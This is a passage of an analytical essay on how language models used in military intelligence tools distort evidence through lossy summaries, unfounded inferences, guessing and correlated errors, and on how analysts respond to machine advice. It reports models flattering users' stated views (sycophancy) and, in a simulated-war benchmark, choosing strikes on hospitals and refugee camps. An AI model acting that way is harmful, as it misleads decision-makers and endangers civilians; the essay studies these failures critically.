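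Summaries can also overgeneralise by dropping the limits on a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from scientific and medical journals. They counted a summary as overgeneralising if it dropped the limits on who a finding applied to, moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did this in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts on this measure. The first two changes would turn "the pickup took long objects to a field on 12 March" into "the occupant moves launch tubes".

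Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Du and colleagues' instruction helped, probably because it specified what to preserve, whereas "be accurate" did not define accuracy. Reducing randomness in word choice also helped, cutting the odds by 76%. These models are now old, and several were already old at the time, so the percentages are a poor guide to what Maven's models do. The differences between models are more useful because they show that a buyer can choose one that broadens claims less.

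### Merged reports and lost sources

Summarising several documents requires deciding which statements describe the same event. Software often does this by similarity of wording, which can be dangerous because, as *Attributable by Construction* (2026) points out, "30 killed" and "47 killed" are rated almost identical. That paper's system adds a second test, which merges two claims only if each implies the other. With this test, 90% of its merges were correct, compared with 71% without it.

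The pickup in entry 4 is a harder case because "a white pickup" and "the pickup from House 9" don't contradict each other. The only warning is the word "possibly", which is the kind of word that models drop. Drone crews make the same mistake when they lose a vehicle and start following a different one.

Losing track of a claim's source does more harm when the claim is reworded than when it is copied exactly. Metales and colleagues showed models a false claim three times, either in identical copies or in different words. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims after three identical copies and all of them after three reworded ones. A note about the shared origin was fully effective against identical copies, but the model still accepted 36% of the claims when they were reworded. A model that restates one informant's remark in a database entry, a folder and a brief is therefore producing the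 more persuasive kind of repetition.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much credit to several reports of one medical trial, even when they could tell that the reports came from the same trial.

### Rewriting a rewrite

Evidence for a strike is summarised several times, so what remains at the end matters more than the loss at each step. If each summary keeps the right certainty for 63% of the statements it mentions, the best rate in Du and colleagues' test, two summaries in a row would keep about 39% and three about 25%. This assumes that surviving one summary doesn't make a hedge more likely to survive the next. That may be too pessimistic, because the hedges that survive may be the more prominent ones.

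In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times, and checked each version's claims against the original. One news item originally described a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a £50,000 car. By the second round the slabs had become one slab. By the tenth the vehicle was a bus, and the £50,000 had become a $50,000 fine. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

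No intelligence staff would translate a report 100 times, so the details of the test matter more than its final result. The Llama model lost about 0.4 percentage points of factual accuracy per round when it translated news articles through French, and 1.8 through Thai. When the chain used four languages and two models, only 5% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds. With the randomness set almost to zero, accuracy in the French chain slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. That setting helps long chains more than it helps targeting, where the chain may have only two or three rounds.

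Mohamed and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters, far smaller than those in Maven, but larger models also introduce errors when they edit documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to professional documents. After 20 interactions, the best of them (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the document marked them. Repeated editing gives a model more chances to damage a document than summarising it once, so the figure applies better to a target folder that a model keeps updating than to a single brief.

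*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents that kept running summaries of their own work. The summaries retained about 81% of the users' constraints, but they dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of the product. A note such as "do not treat as confirmed" or "same informant as entry 2" belongs to the group dropped more often.

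### Tests on intelligence-style reports

No public test measures how often models damage intelligence reports when summarising them for targeting. A survey of open-source intelligence, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), found no paper in which a model fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which requires every claim to be traceable and disagreements between sources to be visible. It also found no paper that measured whether people made better decisions with the help of such a system. The military literature offers even less evidence. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an informal trial in which Microsoft's Copilot summarised a handbook passage and a mission report. It reports that Copilot "performed well" but gives no error count.

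The closest substitute for intelligence reporting is disaster reporting. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compares 121 situation reports by humanitarian organisations with 261 that two DeepSeek models wrote from social media posts about the same five disasters. Kumar scored each report on 15 kinds of information that professionals normally include. For the cyclone with the most reports, the best machine version scored 0.827 and the professionals 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under another scoring model, the professionals scored higher.

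The machine reports were much weaker on provenance than the professional ones, giving their own date, issuing organisation and authority less often in all 12 comparisons. For the three main disasters, they also contained only 5–11% of the figures in that day's official reports. Most of those official figures had never appeared in the posts the models were summarising. Of the models' own numbers, 85–90% also appeared in the posts, and 24 of the 25 matches Kumar checked by hand were genuine. A model that summarises one database for a target folder is limited in the same way, and its summary can cover every expected heading but miss the decisive remark because it is in another system.

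In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), two human experts gave model-written peacebuilding reports 62–64% of the available points for relevance and completeness. GPT gave its own reports 100%. A command will learn very little about the quality of a model's summaries by asking the same model to grade them.

### What summarising repairs

People also damage evidence when they summarise it without software. The drone crew at Uruzgan left two children out of its reporting. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes that clinicians had written against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind, but clinicians also removed uncertainty, for example by recording "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

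It would be wrong to compare this directly with the same group's finding that 31% of 565 AI-drafted notes contained a verified failure, because the two audits used different standards. The human notes faced a much stricter one. Where researchers did apply the same standard to both, human writers beat the models in two studies and roughly tied with them in a third:

| Study | Human summaries | Model summaries |
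|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee, 100 medical articles | No significant difference from the articles in how broad the conclusions were | Nearly five times the odds of a broad generalisation, compared with the human summaries |
| Liu and colleagues, five collections of documents | Ranked above each model in 66–90% of comparisons | Rated lower on faithfulness; GPT and Claude rated higher on coherence |
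| Kumar, disaster reports | 0.821 for completeness on the main event | 0.827 for the best model version |

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, used much newer models than Peters and Chin-Yee, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of xAI's Grok models, although Grok is now one of the options in Maven. In some cases their human raters preferred the models' fluency to the human writers', which is a concern because a reader may mistake a smooth paragraph for a reliable one. Even so, the human writers in these studies were mostly experts or professionals with time to read the document.

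Analysts in a fast campaign don't have time to read every report. Suppose a file holds 400 reports, one of which contains evidence that clears the subject, and the analyst can read 40 of them. If nothing marks out the important report, the analyst has a 10% chance of seeing that evidence. A model that reads all 400 and mentions half of the important statements, roughly the rate in Du and colleagues' test, raises the chance to 50%. But if the file holds only 40 reports, the analyst could read them all, and relying on the summary instead cuts the chance from 100% to 50%.

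The same tool with the same error rate can therefore help or harm, depending on whether analysts would otherwise have read the reports it summarises. An analyst who searches by keyword or starts with the newest reports would do better than 10%, so the gain would be smaller. The 2019 remark about the Minab site was in effect an unread report.

### Links to the source lines

The obvious remedy is to link each sentence of the summary to the source lines it is based on. In the House 9 summary, this would help readers catch several errors. Clicking on "a building the group uses" would take them to "left last year", and clicking on "regularly" would take them to a report of a single trip.

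A link to a source helps only if it is right and somebody opens it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that wrote research reports with links to web pages. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of links worked, and the leading models' links usually led to a page on the right topic. But those pages could fail to support the specific claims they were cited for nearly half the time. The models also had to search the web, which is harder than summarising a fixed folder, but the result shows why a working link is weak evidence that a sentence is correct.

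Software can check the links between claims and sources, with limited success. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight models judged whether a source supported a claim. The best score was 0.75, where 1 means no false acceptances or rejections, and the differences between models could be due to chance. The test was deliberately difficult, because only 18% of the claims had real support.

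Links also do little to show that sources share an origin. The phrase "two sources" would link to entries 2 and 3, and each entry would support the sentence. Readers would discover that both entries came from the same informant only if they read as far as the source note, so the software has to link to the original informant as well as to the document.

An omitted fact has no sentence in the summary, so there is no link to its source. Automatic checkers also struggle with omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of model-based checker on pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the checkers scored the bad note lower 79–94% of the time. When the error was a missing fact, they did so 50–63% of the time, where 50% is chance. In a separate experiment, human reviewers caught omissions about as often as other errors, but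 they had to read the source, which uses up the time that the summary saved.

Checkers did better, though they still missed most omissions, when Fox and colleagues had the model list the facts in the transcript and then check each one against the note. This always gave the model something definite to look for. One version caught 25% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 3% of sound notes. A cheaper version caught 37%, with false alarms on 6%.

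For a short log, a simpler check is to have software list every entry that no sentence in the summary cites. For the first summary of House 9, the list would contain entries 1 (the children) and 7 (the water), which an analyst could read in ten seconds. For a folder of 400 reports, the list would be nearly as long as the folder, so it would have to be ranked. Lin's detector does this for hospital records. It learned which sentences clinicians copied into their own summaries before language models were common, and it flags similar sentences that a model's summary lacks. This takes under 20 seconds and costs 13 cents or less. A targeting version would have to learn from old target briefs, and if the analysts who wrote them rarely mentioned irrigation ditches, it would not flag the water either.

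## What a model's own inferences add

The summaries of House 9 went wrong because they changed what the reports contained. A model can also reproduce every report faithfully and then draw a wrong conclusion, which is harder to check. "The pickup visited the depot on three Thursdays" restates the evidence, and a reader can compare it with the log. "The occupant is resupplying the group" is an inference. A link can take the reader to the three visits, but no log entry shows that they were for resupply. Whether the inference is sound depends on how often people who are not fighters visit depots.

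A model writes its own inferences in the same confident prose as the facts it takes from its sources. In pattern-of-life work, the inferences that matter most are that two names belong to one person, that a routine is suspicious, that contact with a group implies membership, and that a gap in the record has a hostile cause.

### Two names for one person

A man may appear under his full name in one report, a nickname in another, and a different spelling in a third. To decide whether the reports describe the same man, a model relies on similar names and shared details, such as a village or a job. It can probably do this better than software that only compares letters, because it can connect "Abu Yusuf" (father of Yusuf) with a man whose son is called Yusuf. But many people may fit the same description.

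Suppose a watch list contains a man from a province of 100,000 men, and 1 in 500 of them has his name. A new report that gives only the name could refer to any of 200 men. If it also gives his village, and 1% of the province's men live there, about two other men still fit. The chance that the report is about the man on the list is then roughly one in three, but a model that writes "the same individual" presents the match as certain.

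A wrong match also corrupts everything filed afterwards, because it merges the two men's records. The fighter's phone calls and his namesake's house then appear to belong to one well-documented person. Failing to match two spellings of one man's name can be just as harmful, because the model may leave out the employment record that clears him. Keeping the records separate and storing the match as a claim with its own evidence would let someone undo it later.

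### Routines and gaps

A model judges whether a routine is suspicious mostly by how closely the routine resembles things it has read about. Many texts describe how insurgents change vehicles or return to the same house, but few record that a plumber makes the same three stops every week. The model therefore has a lot of material on how often fighters do something and little on how often everyone else does, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires both. This is an argument about training data, not a measured result. Despite its faults, SKYNET compared its couriers with 100,000 random phones. A language model reading one man's file has no such comparison unless someone supplies it.

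Gaps in the data have the same problem. Suppose a man's phone goes silent for an evening. He may have switched it off to avoid tracking, or the battery may have died. Suppose also that, because of power cuts, 30% of fighters' phones and 20% of other people's phones go silent on a typical evening. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and the silence raises the probability that he is a fighter from 10% to 14%. A model that assumes only 1% of other people's phones go silent would use a ratio of 30 and arrive at 77%.

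An analyst could settle this question by checking whether the neighbours' phones also went silent. Some gaps exist only because the drone was elsewhere, and those aren't evidence of anything. A model given the reports but not the surveillance schedule can't distinguish these gaps from meaningful ones.

### Contacts

Suppose that 2% of the men in a town belong to an armed group, and that an ordinary man is in touch with 150 others, whom he knows for reasons unrelated to the group. Then

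> chance that he knows at least one member = 1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

In this town, nearly every member knows another member, but so does nearly everyone else. Being "in contact with known members" sounds incriminating, but its likelihood ratio is barely above 1, so it is almost no evidence of membership.

The number of a man's contacts who are members, and what they talk about, would be better evidence. Doctors, shopkeepers and reporters like Ahmad Zaidan would still stand out, though, and a model working from a list of names and call times has little information to distinguish them from members.

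Inferences from association can also become circular. For example, analysts may label one man a member because he calls another, and label the second man a member because of the same calls. A model that describes each man as "an associate of a known member" restates both files accurately, even though neither label has independent support.

### Guessing when the file has no answer

A model could avoid many of these mistakes by declining to answer when it lacks enough evidence. Models differ greatly in how often they do this.

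Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and engineering. The current version has 3,000 open-ended questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

| Model and setting, autumn 2026 | Hallucination rate |
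|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is the source of the OpenAI figures and also ranks Astra second for factual knowledge. So knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are separate abilities. LFM3-1.7B, by contrast, is tiny and presumably knows very little. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks first for knowledge, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right.

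Models can do well without guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported in October that Carbon led the whole test at its high setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that, on an older version of the test, GPT-6 Astra cut the rate of guessing to 51% from its predecessor's 92% without losing accuracy.

For intelligence work, the hallucination rate probably matters more than accuracy. The file often doesn't contain the answers analysts most want, such as who owns a pickup or why a man visits a house. Suppose analysts ask 200 questions and the file doesn't contain the answers to 80. A model that guesses on 59% of those 80 would produce about 47 unfounded answers, and one that guesses on 4% would produce about 3.

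The numbers would differ in practice, because AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, and a model with a target folder can look things up. Still, a buyer who compared models only on accuracy would miss a more than tenfold difference. Maven users' options include OpenAI's ChatGPT, but the version and settings they use are not public.

### Words for probability

When a model does express doubt, it usually uses words. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call "very likely" happen about as often as the phrase suggests, which requires some agreement about what the phrase means.

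*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), a paper on how models and people differ in their use of probability words, combines several studies of human usage. On average, people take "very likely" to mean about 85%, "unlikely" about 20% and "very unlikely" about 12%. But people vary widely in how they use such words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. A commander who reads that a man is "possibly" a courier might reasonably take it as a faint suspicion or as near certainty.

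People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common. This is sensible in conversation, but it can lead readers to count the base rate twice. If an analyst has already allowed for how many fighters live in the district before writing "possible", a reader who believes the district is full of fighters will raise the probability again.

Models also add their own distortion when they use probability words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank these words in much the same order as people do but attach different probabilities to them. The mismatch is hard to notice because the output looks normal. Suppose a model labels 200 buildings "very likely" military. A reader who takes that to mean 85% expects about 30 mistakes, but if the model's "very likely" is right only 60% of the time, there are 80 mistakes.

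Asking the model again is a poor test, since the same paper found that consistency and calibration are only loosely related. A better test is to take old cases whose answers are now known and count how many of the claims the model called "very likely" were true. Armed forces could do this only where somebody established the truth, and the post-strike records are missing many of those cases.

### Leading questions

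Analysts rarely ask neutral questions, because someone who asks "Is this building a barracks?" already has a reason to think it is.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. The models were systematically biased towards answering yes. In just over half of the cases, the percentages of false claims accepted by two models added up to more than 100%, so at least one of the two accepted more than half of the false claims.

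The models ranged from very small to very large, and current commercial models may well be less prone to this bias. But even a moderate bias toward yes makes a yes weak evidence. If a model asked whether a building is a barracks answers yes for 95% of barracks and 60% of other buildings, the likelihood ratio of a yes is about 1.6, which raises a 10% suspicion only to 15%. An officer who treats the answer as a finding will be far more confident than that.

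Users can add a second bias by stating their own opinion, because models tend to side with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. If an analyst writes "we assess that this man is a courier, please review the evidence" and the model agrees, the reply may only restate the analyst's view. Filing it as a separate assessment would then count that view twice, the same mistake as counting one informant twice.

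Analysts can use paired claims as a quick check by asking the question both ways in separate sessions. If a model accepts both "this is a barracks" and "this is a school" when only one can be true, it has contradicted itself, and the analyst can discard both answers without knowing what the building is. This is useful for classified files, where there are no verified answers to compare against.

The check misses errors that a model makes consistently. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the bias towards answering yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the check cannot distinguish from a correct answer.

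### What a second model's agreement is worth

Measurements show that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Asking a second company's model to check an inference is therefore a weaker safeguard than it would be if their mistakes were unrelated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

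*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined whether models give such answers inconsistently. When GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer to a science question, both scored high on a measure of consistency (about 0.85 and 0.78). This is weak evidence at most, because there were only 12 shared mistakes and the overlap was not statistically significant.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

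> both accept = *p₁* × *p₂* + ρ × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)) × √(*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

Suppose two models each accept 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If their errors are independent, they jointly accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they jointly accept 4% + 0.3 × 16% = 8.8%. The second model then accepts 44% of the false claims that the first one accepted, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 2 instead of 4.5. If an analyst thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true after hearing from the first model, the second model's agreement should raise that to about 67%, rather than the 82% they would reach by assuming independence.

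The experiments used paired claims, half of them true, and up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Few of the people in a surveillance database are fighters, so a much larger share of the claims both models accept there could be false.

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues measured this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Depending on the type of probe, pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 or from 0.42 to 0.35. The share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a command would learn more by testing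 its particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

Of these tests, the one most like judging a person from a file is about hiring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared their ratings with people's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula for overlapping sources given earlier, five such models count as about 1.4 independent ones.

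The same paper simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, against well under 1% if employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, so not all of these rejections were errors. But if one model happens to judge a person's file unfavorably, the next is likely to do the same, and headquarters that consult different models may all reach the same wrong conclusion about him.

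### Choosing targets in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a public benchmark that tests language models directly on targeting decisions. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, a single model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on "dual-use" sites such as power stations and railway stations, and five on civilian sites such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

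Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use sites and gave each an expected death toll, averaged from three past attacks on similar places.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Only Llama and Gemini differed significantly in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ significantly in the number of dual-use strikes, which can be lawful. The average expected toll of a civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

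Each run allowed up to 252 choices (six countries, each taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns). If every country used all its actions, even Llama's 3.5 civilian strikes per run would be about 1.4% of choices. That rate is low, but a campaign involves many choices, so the strikes can still add up.

The benchmark differs greatly from real targeting. The menu labels the hospital as a hospital, so a model that picks it has made a terrible choice about a correctly identified target. At Minab, the planners believed they were attacking a base. The benchmark therefore measures almost nothing about misidentification and is more relevant to whether a model should recommend targets at all. Drinkall also acknowledges that a menu with so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, that the game leaves out uncertain information, and that there is no human baseline. The models tested are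 also old now.

Results from such games depend heavily on the set-up. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a similar game with a small Mistral model and scored how far each country escalated. Nearly eliminating the randomness in the model's word choice cut the score by 48%. Telling the model to think through ways to de-escalate cut it by 57%, though this added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model and ten runs per setting are too little evidence for that conclusion, and an equally short instruction may increase escalation just as easily.

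### Innocent explanations

The best argument for letting a model draw inferences is that it can suggest explanations people have stopped considering. After several hours, the troops following Zemari Ahmadi's car were no longer seriously considering that he might be anything other than a militant. A model isn't biased toward the first judgement unless the prompt makes it so, and it can list possible reasons for a man to load containers into a car much faster than an analyst can. Its training data also includes a lot about ordinary jobs, which is the kind of context the watchers in Uruzgan lacked.

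The evidence for this is indirect. Elbaum and Panter found that a short instruction can shift what a model considers. Telling the model what to think about worked much better than giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation, which reduced the score by only 8%. But their game has no correct answers, and a calmer choice is not necessarily more accurate.

The Colombian law test is more encouraging in one respect. Although voting among the 15 models worked badly, at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen people guessing at random on four-option questions would include the right answer about as often (98.7%), but they would tend to name every option, while the models that erred mostly chose the same wrong answer. A list of all the models' answers would therefore usually be short and contain the right one. This suggests using several models to collect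 possible explanations, and ignoring how many of them favour each.

No public experiment seems to have given such a list to a team committed to a wrong identification, so nobody knows how often it would contain the true explanation. Real cases also don't come with four options, and a model that has read only the team's file, in which the man is already "the suspect", may offer weak alternatives.

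A list of innocent explanations should not lower anyone's suspicion by itself. A competent model could write one for any file, including a real bomber's, so the list has a likelihood ratio of 1. It is useful if it leads someone to check something specific. In the invented calculation about Kabul, eight hours of misread stops raised the troops' belief that the driver was a bomber to about 74%. Suppose a model had suggested that he might work for a charity, and a phone call confirmed that the car belonged to one and was on its usual route. If that confirmation is 50 times as probable for an aid worker as for a bomber, the belief falls to about 5%, but without the call it should stay at about 74%.

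## How analysts respond to machine advice

A model's inference, whether wrong or useful, has no effect if the analyst rejects or ignores it. Because a person normally reviews the model's output before it enters the target folder, the model's effect on misidentification depends on which outputs that person accepts.

Older experiments on this question relied heavily on pilots. More recently, several research groups have tested cadets, soldiers and members of the public on military tasks. None of the newer experiments reproduces an analyst's work on a target folder, but they come much closer than the earlier ones did.

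### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when software labels a school a barracks and an analyst nominates it as a target despite an image showing a playground. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no warning. If the software lists 30 doubtful records and the school isn't among them, the analyst may never open the image.

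Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine. This motive is hard to establish, since someone who keeps their own answer may distrust software or may be sure of what they saw.

Relying too much on machine advice and wrongly rejecting it have both probably cost lives. In 2003 the US Patriot air-defence system was involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation that habitually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.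 A general rule to trust the software, or one to doubt it, would have helped in only one of these cases.

In the Minab case, commanders bypassed correct warnings about old data, reportedly to save time rather than because they distrusted the software, so neither label fits well.

### Following wrong advice

The best measurements come from Horowitz and Kahn, who asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the shapes of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still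 in testing.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to match wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the figures were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

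The two pairs differ mainly in their denominators. The 3.9% is 20 cases out of 516, and 516 is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice, right or wrong (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so cadets could not have followed wrong advice in them. The regression used only rounds with wrong advice, which roughly halves the denominator and doubles the rate.

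Even the higher figures probably understate how easily people gave up a right answer. Some participants had already misidentified the aircraft when the wrong advice arrived. The advice agreed with them, so they had nothing to switch. In practice the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were right equally often, the rates look like this:

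| Rounds counted | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only those with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only those with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The last row estimates how often people who have the right answer abandon it when a machine gives a different one, which is what a targeting staff would most want to know. The estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and hid no information.

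It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues point to West Point's military training and its teaching about AI, but concede that they cannot prove either was the cause. Knowledge of AI is a weak explanation, since neither background in AI nor stated trust in it predicted errors in their regression. Another possible explanation is that the civilians were guessing. They scored 52% in practice, about what chance would produce, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets were volunteers (236 of the 529 the course director emailed).

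The description of the adviser did influence the cadets. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers called it extensively tested and in 4.6% when they called it still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%) made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgement, which is fair given what the cadets knew. But the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other one, so an unfounded claim about testing would presumably have influenced the cadets just as much.

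An Australian experiment found even less influence. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers. Each played the gunner of a remote weapon covering a reconnaissance party and watched 12 clips in which a stranger appeared. The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in another. Some clips had boxes and labels imitating an object-recognition program, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

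In clips where a stranger held either a rifle or a camera, trainees decided correctly much less often when it was a camera. The published coefficients imply about 93% correct decisions for a rifle and 29% for a camera in the sharper footage, if they come from an ordinary logit model, the usual choice for this design. At those rates, most trainees shot the person with the camera, and correct labels did not measurably reduce this error.

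With 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Dobos and colleagues had also told participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. In the blurrier camera-and-rifle footage, participants made somewhat worse decisions on clips without labels, but this may be due to chance.

### Rejecting right advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that people discount correct advice more readily than they accept incorrect advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their aversion to machine advice.

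These percentages probably don't measure distrust, because they appear to count a rejection whenever the advice was right and the participant did not switch. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and then learned that the AI agreed, had no reason to switch. If the advice was right in about 258 of the 516 rounds, the 229 recorded rejections would be 89% of those rounds, which is implausibly high for distrust.

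The practice scores allow a rough correction. In about 200 of the cadets' 229 "rejections", the cadet would already have been right. That leaves about 30 real rejections in about 60 rounds where the advice could have helped. The same calculation for the civilians leaves about 300 in 380. So the cadets may have done much better than the civilians, despite the apparent tie. This estimate is fragile, especially for the cadets, because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

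The design also makes it hard to call rejecting the advice a mistake. In a choice between two answers, an adviser that is right at random half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, since it calls friendly aircraft hostile as often as it calls hostile aircraft hostile. Across the whole experiment, people who ignored the adviser therefore lost nothing, though they couldn't have known this because they received no feedback after the practice rounds.

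The largest military experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion, especially where the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The study found no automation bias.

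Shereshevsky uses the result to criticise legal scholars who assume that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends. He is right that the assumption had little military evidence behind it, and he adds that a single study can't settle the matter. But the finding compares approval of human and machine recommendations, so officers can show aversion to the machine and still approve far too many of its nominations. Suppose officers approve 60 of 100 wrong nominations from human analysts and 50 of 100 wrong ones from a machine. An experimenter would record aversion to the machine, but officers would still have approved half of its misidentifications.

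Experiments cannot reproduce the workload or the anger of a real campaign. Early press reports from Gaza described officers approving the Lavender system's suggestions within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders cannot easily test either account.

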